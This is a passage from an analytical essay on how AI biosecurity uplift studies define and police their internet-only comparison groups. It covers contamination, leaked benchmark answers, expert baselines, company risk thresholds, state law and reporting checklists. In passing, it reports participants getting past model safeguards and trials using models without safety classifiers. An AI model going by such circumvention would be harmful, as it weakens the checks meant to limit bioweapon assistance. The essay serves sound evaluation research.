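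Blocking an AI search summary is harder than blocking a chatbot. A chatbot usually has its own web address, which a network filter can block. An AI Overview arrives from the same address as the search results, so software on the device has to remove it and leave the links in place. A firewall that blocks known AI tools can also miss new ones, because it works from a list and websites keep adding assistants. Researchers could run the same searches on a study laptop every morning and save the pages, so that they would notice when a block stopped working.

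| Study | How it kept AI out | How it could detect use | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Threat of disqualification | Proctor watching the experts' screens | Use by students |
| Zhang and colleagues | Instructions, and Google's "Web" tab | Log of models on the study's platform | AI on other sites or on a personal device |
| Hong and colleagues | Firewalls on devices and the network | Browsing records and an exit survey | AI at home, on a personal device, or in an unlisted tool |

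Supervision probably works best for short text tasks, because a proctor can watch a whole five-hour session. In an eight-week trial, participants go home every day. Active Site's ban on home study also covered AI help, but a laboratory firewall can't enforce that ban at home.

### What participants reported

When participants finished the trial or left it, Active Site asked whether they had used an AI tool at any time during the study. Of the 76 people in the internet-only arm, 65 said they never had. Two said they had done so once, and two said occasionally, meaning in no more than a quarter of the sessions. Nobody reported frequent use. The other seven gave no data, because they declined the survey when they withdrew or the researchers lost contact with them.

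Four of the 69 people who answered, or 6%, admitted using AI. If all seven who gave no data had also used it, the total would be 11 of 76, or 14%. The true number could be higher than 11, because some people may not have wanted to admit breaking a rule in a study that paid them. The survey also misses people who used AI without noticing, for example by reading a page written by a model.

The wording of the question also creates some doubt. Participants were asked whether they had ever used an AI tool during the study, which, read literally, includes using one to write an e-mail at home. Most of the group were undergraduates, so it would be surprising if 94% of those who answered had avoided AI for an entire summer. Most respondents probably thought the question was only about the study's tasks.

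Hong and colleagues report that excluding the four people who admitted using AI did not change any conclusion. The main estimate could still have changed a lot, because only five people in the internet-only arm completed the core tasks. If all four were among those five, which is very unlikely, excluding them would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to about 3.7, and the difference between the arms still would not have been statistically significant. Publishing the risk ratios with and without the four people would show how much the estimate changed.

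Excluding people who broke the rules can also introduce bias. Removing them raises the baseline if they turned to AI because they were struggling, but lowers it if they were the most determined people in the group. The better main analysis keeps everyone in their assigned arm, as Hong and colleagues did, with a separate estimate of how much contamination could have affected the results.

### How contamination lowers measured uplift

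Suppose that 10% of people succeed at a task with the web alone and 30% succeed with a model. The true risk ratio is 3.0. If a share f of the internet-only arm secretly uses a model and gets its full benefit, the arm's measured success rate is

measured baseline = C + f × (M − C)

where C is the true baseline and M is the model arm's success rate. With 76 people in the internet-only arm, four secret users raise the baseline to 0.10 + (4 ÷ 76) × 0.20, or about 11.1%. The table also shows the effect on a harder task, with true rates of 1% and 10%.

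| Secret users in the internet-only arm | Measured baseline | Difference | Risk ratio | Risk ratio on the harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 20.0 points | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 of 76 | 11.1% | 18.9 points | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| 11 of 76 | 12.9% | 17.1 points | 2.3 | 4.3 |

As with a change in the resource rule, the ratio is most sensitive when the baseline is low. On the harder task, 11 secret users cut it by more than half. The difference in success rates is more robust, since it shrinks only in proportion to the share of secret users, f. Researchers who know f can correct the difference by dividing it by 1 − f. With four secret users, 18.9 ÷ 0.947 recovers the original 20 points.

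The same correction suggests that contamination had little effect on the Active Site trial's cell culture result. The measured risk ratio was 1.25. The true ratio would be 1.26 if four people had received the full benefit of a model, and 1.30 if 11 had. Even these corrections are probably too large. The four people who admitted using AI did so rarely, and the seven who gave no data had left the trial or lost touch with it, so few of them are likely to have succeeded. Contamination by a helpful model also can't explain why the model arm did slightly worse on the core tasks, because it would move the ratio towards 1 but not below it.

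The study by Zhang and colleagues had no adherence survey like Active Site's, but its scores limit how much contamination there can have been. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the internet-only arm scored 5.1% and the model arm 27.7%. If people without any AI would have scored 3% by guessing, the formula gives f as (5.1 − 3) ÷ (27.7 − 3), or 9%. Even if they would have scored zero, f could be no higher than 18%. This assumes that secret users did as well as the model arm. If many people secretly used a model but gained little from it, their use would be harder to detect in the scores, but it would also have raised the baseline less.

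Answer lengths also suggest that copying from models was uncommon in the internet-only arm. Participants averaged about 92 words per response with models and 41 without them. If many people there had pasted in a model's text, their answers would probably have been longer.

Zhang and colleagues used language models to label the written responses, and the label "LLM refusal" appeared at least once for 22% of participants in the internet-only arm and 25% in the model arm. The internet-only participants should not have encountered any refusals, because they were not allowed to use a model. The labelling was probably unreliable, since real refusals should have been far more common in the model arm. Checking the labelled responses from the internet-only arm by hand would show whether any of them described a conversation with a chatbot.

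### When the web contains the answers

A baseline can be too high even when every AI tool is blocked, because the test answers may be online. A few participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found complete questions from two public benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, on the web. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and gathered more on the other benchmarks. They kept LAB-Bench because participants could find very few of its questions, and they asked people not to look at the answers. They trusted participants to comply because hourly staff gained nothing by cheating.

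Ending one test early was a reasonable response, because nobody can easily tell whether a correct answer came from reasoning or from a page that listed it. The request about LAB-Bench is weaker protection, because someone who sees an answer on a page can't forget it, even if they had intended to follow the instruction. Browsing records would have let the researchers drop the affected answers.

Leaked answers can reduce measured uplift by letting the internet-only arm find online what it could not have worked out. The model arm can find the same pages, but the model may also have learned the answers in training. In that case the leak may increase measured uplift, because the model arm can get the answers directly from the model while the internet-only arm has to search for them.

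The leak may also have affected the results on Humanity's Last Exam, the main exception to the pattern of models working alone outscoring the novices who used them. Novices with models scored 27.8%, the best model alone scored 21.1%, and the average model scored 10.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended problems. Some of the advantage may instead have come from people finding answers on the web, which a model without a browser could not do. The study used only 18 questions from this benchmark, with one participant on each, so two or three leaked answers could account for much of the gap.

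Keeping the test private is the simplest defence. Zhang and colleagues gave each benchmark a code name to make cheating harder, and several were not public. OpenAI kept its tasks and marking scheme secret and had participants sign confidentiality agreements. Its main concern was that the material could help someone cause harm, but secrecy also protects the baseline if the study is repeated.

Wet-lab tasks are less vulnerable to published answers, because participants still have to do the lab work successfully. But Hong and colleagues have published their tasks, pass marks and a step-by-step account of where participants failed, and other researchers have described mistakes that models made on the cloning task. Participants in a repeat of the trial could find all of this with an ordinary search and learn which problems to expect. The next team could block those papers for both arms, or change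 details such as the DNA fragments while keeping the difficulty about the same.

### Whether blocking AI makes the baseline too low

An internet-only arm without AI summaries works well as a fixed point of comparison but less well as a measure of what people can do today. If the summaries help, blocking them puts the baseline below what an ordinary person can reach, so the new model looks more useful than it would be to that person. A company deciding whether to release a model might reasonably want to know what it adds to a web that already includes AI.

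The study sets out to measure AI's contribution. AI Overviews run on Gemini, and Gemini models accounted for about a third of the model arm's usage in the Active Site trial. Leaving the summaries on would have given the internet-only arm a weaker form of the same help and hidden part of AI's effect.

The effect of summaries on the baseline also depends on their quality. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade AI Overviews against marking schemes written by physicians, and the summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. Where physicians had anticipated a particular inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries contained it. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims in the summaries they collected. Novices who trust a wrong summary and stop reading may do worse than with links alone, so switching summaries on could lower the baseline for some tasks.

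A study with three groups could serve both purposes. The success rates below are invented.

| Group | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Web with AI blocked | 10% |
| Ordinary web, including AI summaries | 15% |
| Ordinary web and a leading model | 30% |

Here AI as a whole triples the success rate, while the leading model doubles the rate people already reach with ordinary search. A regulator who wants to know how much AI has changed the risk since before chatbots existed would use the first ratio, and a company deciding on a single release would use the second.

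A study that can include only one comparison group should probably block AI, because that condition is easier to reproduce. Google keeps changing when its AI summaries appear, so two teams that both allowed "ordinary search" a year apart would give their participants different amounts of help. The researchers can still estimate how much AI help they blocked. After the trial, they could run the internet-only arm's recorded searches through an ordinary search engine, count how many produce an AI summary, and ask experts whether each summary would have helped.

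## Comparing studies and thresholds that assume different baselines

Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI and Hong and colleagues at Active Site both barred their comparison groups from using AI, but their results seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them, while Hong and colleagues found no significant difference. Averaging the two results wouldn't show how much models help novices. That requires knowing how much of the gap comes from the tasks and how much from the conditions in each study, including what the comparison groups could read.

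### Seven differences and one gap

| | Scale AI study | Active Site trial |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Written questions and coding problems | Five laboratory tasks |
| Time | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks |
| Participants | 10 people without scientific training, and 47 with technical backgrounds | 153 people, mostly undergraduates, half of them studying biological subjects |
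| Models | Mid-2025 models with their usual safeguards | Mid-2025 models without safety classifiers |
| Practice with AI | Some had experience of testing or prompting models | Everyone took a four-hour course |
| Main measure | Accuracy across all tests, as an odds ratio | Completion of three core tasks, as a risk ratio |
| Resource rule | Web search and "other information sources" | A published list, with no contact with other people and no home study |

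The two studies differ least in their models, since participants in both used systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The models in the Scale AI study had safeguards, but 89.6% of the participants who used those models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Weaker models are therefore unlikely to explain Active Site's smaller effect.

Putting both results on the same scale removes part of the gap. The Scale AI odds ratio of 4.16 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 3.5 (interval roughly 2.4 to 5.3) if the baseline was 5%. The best comparison is Active Site's pooled estimate for a typical task, 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), because the 0.79 for the core tasks is based on only nine successes. The two intervals just overlap. The Scale AI estimate is about 2.5 times Active Site's, and the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of 1.2 to 5.3 for that ratio. The studies probably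 disagree, but the difference could be anywhere from slight to fivefold.

A regression across many studies, the usual way to separate the causes of such a gap, can't work here. Even if all seven studies in the earlier table of rules had reported comparable results, a regression with an overall average and one term for each difference in the table above would have eight unknowns and only seven data points. Infinitely many solutions would fit perfectly, including some in which the resource rule explains the whole gap and others in which it explains none of it.

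The published rules weakly suggest that the resource rule is not the main cause. Active Site banned all contact with other people, which probably favours the models, and the Scale AI rule was broader on paper. The larger uplift should therefore have appeared at Active Site, but it appeared at Scale AI. For the rule to explain the whole gap, a different rule would have had to raise the Scale AI baseline from 5% to about 12% without helping the model arm at all. A library login seems unlikely to have done that, given that the internet-only novices' scores barely improved with more time to search.

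The task is a more likely explanation for the gap between the two studies. Under a single rule, the Scale AI study produced ratios from 0.9 on the long virology problem to 5.4 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a wider spread than the gap between the studies. But the long virology problem also came with a free paper, so this comparison mixes the effect of the task with that of the resources.

A repeat of the Active Site trial would be more useful if, at the end of the eight weeks, participants in both arms also answered written laboratory questions under the resource rule they had been following. The participants, models and rule would then be the same for the written and bench tasks. If the models gave a large advantage on the questions and a small one at the bench, the difference would come from the type of work or from the time and scoring that go with it.

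*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring five abilities separately: finding information, planning an experiment, troubleshooting, carrying out the physical work, and recovering from failure. Resource rules probably affect these abilities differently. A journal subscription should help most with finding information, and a colleague with troubleshooting. If two studies reported the five abilities separately, readers could compare their results for troubleshooting alone. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which draws on the Los Alamos team's pilot, similarly advises future studies to focus more on how uplift happens and less on statistical significance.

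### Experts with half an hour

The Scale AI study also has a baseline problem within its own results. It compares novices using models with both internet-only novices and experts. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource they found helpful except language models or colleagues. Novices with models outscored the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people from varied non-expert backgrounds can match or exceed experts on such tasks with a model's help.

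| Test | Novices with models | Experts without models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 22.2% | 1.25 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% | 1.33 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% | 0.78 |

In these tests, the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, three to six times as long as the experts had. The ratios therefore combine the effects of the model, the extra time and the difference in training.

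The leads are also small enough for the time limit to matter. The experts would have caught up with three or four more correct answers out of every 60 on the virology test and about four more out of 40 on the pathogen test. An expert who has just found the right paper when the half-hour ends could plausibly gain that much from another hour. The novices without models gained little from extra time, but unlike virologists, they often didn't know what to look for.

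Chance could also account for some of this. Two novices worked on each question. If both had models, which is the most generous assumption, the model arm gave 120 answers on the virology test. The margin of error on 27.7% is then about eight points either way, and the lead was 5.5 points. On the pathogen test, the margin would be about 11 points, and the lead was 10.3. The same caution applies to the experts' win on molecular biology.

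The researchers could correct for time without recruiting anyone by comparing the novices' best guesses at the first 30-minute checkpoint with the experts' scores. This would be a fair comparison because the experts had at most half an hour. Scores in the model arm rose over time on most benchmarks, including the pathogen test, so its lead over the experts was probably smaller at 30 minutes than at the end, and on some tests there may have been no lead.

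The rule against asking colleagues also lowers the experts' score. If an expert could consult one equally able colleague, their chances of knowing the answer were independent, and they could always tell who was right, their success rate on the virology test would be 1 − 0.778², or about 39%, well above the novices' 27.7%. Real pairs would do worse, because virologists are likely to miss the same questions and may not recognise the right answer when one of them has it. Still, scientists consult each other all the time, and a real pair could easily score above or below the novices.

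The experts could use "any resources", which would cover reading material such as an employer's journal subscriptions, textbooks and their own notes. Restricting them to the open web would probably have lowered their scores and made the novices look better, but only a little, because 15 minutes is barely long enough to read one paper.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns about this kind of comparison. People, like models, perform below their ability if the test doesn't draw it out, so a group without enough time, tools or motivation can produce "an artificially low baseline", which makes the model look riskier than it is. The Scale AI result is good evidence that novices with models can outscore an expert who works alone and fast, but much weaker evidence that they can outscore one who works the way experts usually do.

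### Usual care in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Many trials compare a new programme with "usual care", meaning whatever the clinic already does. Usual care may be a leaflet at one clinic and regular appointments with a specialist nurse at another. Two trials of the same programme can reach different results because their comparison groups received different help.

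In *Standard care quality determines treatment outcomes in control groups of HAART-adherence intervention studies* (2009), Marijn de Bruin, Wolfgang Viechtbauer and colleagues measured the effect of different baselines in trials of programmes that help people with HIV take their medicines reliably. Articles seldom described usual care in detail, so the team sent each trial's authors a checklist of what clinic staff did for control patients and scored the answers from 0 to 30. The scores ranged from 3.7 to 27.8. In trials with higher scores, more control patients had an undetectable level of virus, which is the aim of treatment, and the relationship was strong (p = 0.002). A new programme tested against care near the top of that range had much less room to show a benefit than one tested against care near the bottom.

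*Estimating the true effectiveness of smoking cessation interventions under variable comparator conditions* (2023), by Jannis Kraiss, Viechtbauer and colleagues, covers 172 trials of help for people who want to stop smoking. The researchers modelled how much each element of support contributed to quitting, in both the treated and the comparison groups, then recalculated every result as if all the trials had used the same comparison group. Against no support, self-help materials raised the quitting rate by about a third and counselling from a psychologist roughly doubled it. The original trials had partly hidden this difference, because researchers tended to test more elaborate programmes against comparison groups that also received more elaborate support.

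Something similar could happen with AI models. A company with a very capable model might run a careful trial with a well-equipped internet-only arm, while a company with a weaker model runs a quick trial against people given a search engine and an hour. The weaker model could then have the larger uplift ratio.

A comparison group can also do badly because of what the researchers tell it. In *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (a nocebo is the harmful counterpart of a placebo), Toshi Furukawa and colleagues studied trials of talking therapy for depression. People who received no treatment had about three times the odds of improving as people on a waiting list. One possible reason is that people who expect treatment later put off helping themselves. No uplift study tells its control group that it will get AI later, but participants do know that others have it. Zhang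 and colleagues note that such expectations could bias their estimates and that no placebo for a language model exists. In the Active Site trial, the internet-only arm's faith in the models grew, which probably didn't help its morale.

The medical method doesn't transfer directly to uplift studies, which have no common outcome and are far too few. The HIV trials shared an outcome that a blood test can measure, and the smoking trials all counted people who had quit. Even the medical results show only an association, because differences between clinics could also reflect differences between their patients. Using a single quality score also means assuming that better care always raises the baseline and narrows the gap, but in uplift studies a source that complements the model can widen the gap.

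The questionnaire is easier to borrow. In 2013 Tammy Hoffmann and colleagues examined 137 non-drug treatments from published trials and judged only 39% of the descriptions good enough for someone else to use the treatment. After the team wrote to the trials' authors, the share rose to 59%. The teams behind the seven uplift studies could probably say within a day whether their participants had library logins, whether a filter blocked shadow libraries and whether anyone posted on a forum, but their memories and logs won't last indefinitely.

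### The baselines that company policies assume

AI companies use uplift results to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold in their safety policies. Each threshold implies a comparison with what people could do without the model, but the companies describe that baseline in very different ways. They also revise these policies often, so a study should cite the version it tested against. The wording below comes from the 2025 versions, except for the definition in Amazon's 2026 study.

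| Policy | Person the threshold describes | What that person has without the model | Closest resource rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to tools available in 2021 | AI blocked, full library access, nothing newer than 2021 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Not listed in the threshold | AI blocked, open web and textbooks |
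| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Actors with low to medium resources | Depends on the company's "reference scenarios" | Depends on the scenario, but could include paid sources |
| Amazon, as Gupta and colleagues define material uplift | A non-expert with some technical education | Other publicly available research or tools | Open web, including community forums |

OpenAI's threshold has the most specific baseline. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Elsewhere in its framework, OpenAI says it tracks harms that people could not already cause with existing tools, and gives 2021 as an example date for those tools. Fixing the year keeps the baseline from rising as tools improve, so that gradual increases in risk still count.

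That baseline is hard to test against because nobody can give participants the web of 2021. Blocking everything published since then would exclude thousands of harmless pages, and nobody could sort them all by date. Today's web with AI removed is a workable substitute. Participants in that arm would have a few extra years of papers and videos, so they would do slightly better than the baseline OpenAI intends, and the study would slightly understate uplift.

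The phrase "unlimited access" matters more than the date. Read literally, it means money and subscriptions are no obstacle, so a control group matching this baseline would have a good library login and any software it wanted. None of the seven studies, including OpenAI's own, clearly provided that. Measured against this baseline, a trial limited to the open web would overstate uplift if paywalled sources substitute for the model, and understate uplift if they complement the model.

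A 2021 baseline still includes some AI. By the end of that year, DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and outside developers could use OpenAI's GPT-3. Whether the control group has a tool like AlphaFold 2 could matter in studies of experts, but hardly in studies of novices who are learning to pipette.

Anthropic's threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and deploy, these weapons. It describes the person well but doesn't list the sources they can use. In its original 2023 policy, the company compared models with "non-AI baselines" and gave search engines and textbooks as examples. A study that matched this wording would need to allow books, which the RAND exercise forbade. Its designers would also have to decide whether to allow library logins, because the policy's example of a basic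 technical background, an undergraduate degree, fits both students, who have logins, and graduates, most of whom lose access soon after they leave.

Google DeepMind's threshold covers models that, in its reference scenarios, give actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. The threshold's wording doesn't specify what those actors could already do. An actor with medium resources could buy journal articles and perhaps pay a specialist, so students who may not e-mail anyone would be a poor comparison group. The group with a human adviser described earlier would be a closer match.

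Gupta and colleagues' examples of public tools include no AI models, but a rival company's chatbot is also publicly available. If the control group could use it, the study would measure what one more model adds when several are already available, which is how Reflection AI tested its open-weight model. The threshold could be read as either allowing or excluding such chatbots, and the results could differ enormously depending on the reading.

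Whether a result crosses a threshold also depends on whether the gain is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes an illustrative passage in which a fictional company treats a gain of at least 30 percentage points among novices as one sign of elevated risk. The Scale AI study's overall gain was more than threefold but only about 12 points, well short of that threshold. Its gain on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test was 30.9 points, just over the threshold. If a slightly wider resource rule had raised the internet-only arm's score on that test from 10.4% to 11.4% without changing the model arm's score, the gain would have been 29.9 points, and the same model would have missed the threshold.

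Policymakers who consider several kinds of attacker need more than one baseline. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can act on information because they pool skills and equipment. State programmes may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high baseline, but even a small improvement could matter more. A ratio measured on students is of little use for judging a state programme, where a large group of specialists would already have full journal access and expert colleagues.

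### Public information in California and New York

Two American state laws contain a different kind of baseline. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, by giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a biological weapon. The law excludes risks from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble the California law, has a similar exclusion.

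This legal exclusion depends on whether the information is publicly accessible, whereas an internet-only arm measures what people manage to do with the sources they find. A novice may fail to find a protocol that has been on a supplier's website for years. In that case, the model arm's advantage would be real uplift, but the information itself might fall under the exclusion.

The more direct test would be to have skilled searchers look for the content of the model's answers in public sources, without seeing the questions that produced them. A study of novices would be the wrong test even with a perfect resource rule, because its baseline depends on the novices' skill as well as on what is available.

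The closest resource rule is the open web with AI blocked, since a foundation model can't count as the public source. Several boundary cases remain:

- **Paywalled articles.** Anyone with a credit card can buy one, so it is arguably accessible to the public, but most people will never see it.
- **Shadow libraries.** A great many people can open them, though the copies are unlawful. A court might hesitate to treat a pirated copy as public access.
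- **Pages written with a model.** The page is a source other than a foundation model, but a foundation model may have produced the text.
- **Scattered information.** Ten facts in ten papers may not be "substantially similar" to one clear set of instructions that combines them.

The last case matters most for uplift. In the Scale AI study, more participants chose explaining concepts than finding information as the most useful help they received. A model that explains, selects and corrects information may add a great deal even when every fact is public. Depending on how broadly the exclusion is read, it would remove most or very little of what the models contributed in that study. The companies will usually be the first to decide how to read it, when they write their risk assessments.

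The phrase "expert-level assistance" raises the same problem as the expert group, because somebody has to choose the expert, the time limit and the sources before judging whether a model's help is at that level. The Scale AI experts, who worked alone for half an hour, would set a much lower standard than a virologist with a day, a library and a colleague to ask.

### What researchers have to report

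Medical journals expect reports of randomised trials to follow CONSORT, a checklist first published in the 1990s and revised in 2025. Researchers must describe both the treatment and the comparator with "sufficient details to allow replication". Under the 2025 version, they must also report what happened during the trial, including how closely participants kept to their assigned conditions and what other care each group received. Researchers who follow SPIRIT, the companion checklist for trial protocols, also explain why they chose the comparator.

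Hong and colleagues state that their Active Site trial satisfies the CONSORT 2025 requirements. Their report is by far the most detailed of the seven, but it doesn't say whether the undergraduates could use their university libraries. The checklist is general, so authors and editors have to work out for themselves which details a replication would need, and nobody had much reason to think about library logins until there were several studies with different baselines.

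TIDieR, a 12-item checklist from 2014, breaks the description of a treatment into more concrete parts. Most of its items apply to an internet-only arm.

| TIDieR item | What it would cover for an internet-only arm | Active Site trial |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Every type of source, including journals and library logins | Listed, apart from subscriptions and shadow libraries |
| How participants received it | Devices, browsers, filters | Study laptops and phones, with firewalls |
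| Where | Laboratory, home or both | Laboratory only |
| When and how much | Hours of access | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Tailoring | Whether some participants had more access than others | Not stated for library accounts |
| How well, in practice | What participants opened and which rules they broke | Search records and an exit survey, but no count of journal use |

Of all the rows, uplift researchers are most likely to skip the one on tailoring, because they tend to treat the internet as the same for everyone.

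CONSORT-AI adds 14 items for medical trials of AI systems, such as which version of the algorithm the researchers used. These items concern the treatment, but the internet-only group needs to be described just as carefully. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists problems that existing standards leave out: poorly defined AI versions, unsanctioned use of models, missing detail on how people worked with AI, weak outcome measures and poor reproducibility. Only unsanctioned use directly concerns the comparison group, although the paper's template sentence has a slot for what that group had. The paper also advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration of people, tasks and tools, and a published resource rule is part of that configuration.

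*STREAM (ChemBio)* comes closest to what uplift studies need, though its 28 criteria apply to benchmark tests and it offers only preliminary guidance on human uplift studies. When a report compares a model with people, developers must at least state how much time the people had and what resources they could use. For full credit, they must also describe how they motivated participants and how long a typical question took. Scale AI's description of its expert group meets the minimum because it gives both the time and the permitted resources.

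However, STREAM's minimum is low. Its own example of a good answer describes participants with "unrestricted internet access, excluding AI assistance tools" and some molecular modelling software. That description would earn credit but leave most rows of the earlier table of rules marked "Not stated". Developers don't always meet even this minimum. Gupta and colleagues write that no single report satisfied STREAM's criteria when the STREAM team examined companies' model reports.

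Companies that publish an uplift factor have little excuse for not listing the types of source that participants were allowed to use. A sentence such as "Participants could use their own library logins" gives no help to an attacker. Secrecy is a legitimate reason to withhold some other details of a biology evaluation, and STREAM lets developers give sensitive material to an independent body instead of publishing it.

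A good description of an internet-only condition would take one paragraph, as in this example with invented numbers: "Participants could open any website during supervised sessions, except that AI tools and AI search summaries were blocked. They could read forums but not post, and could not contact anyone outside the study. They could use their own library logins, but a filter blocked shadow libraries. Of the 80 people in the internet-only arm, 52 had a login and 19 opened at least one paywalled article." Another team could copy these rules, and readers could see that most participants with a login never opened a paywalled article.
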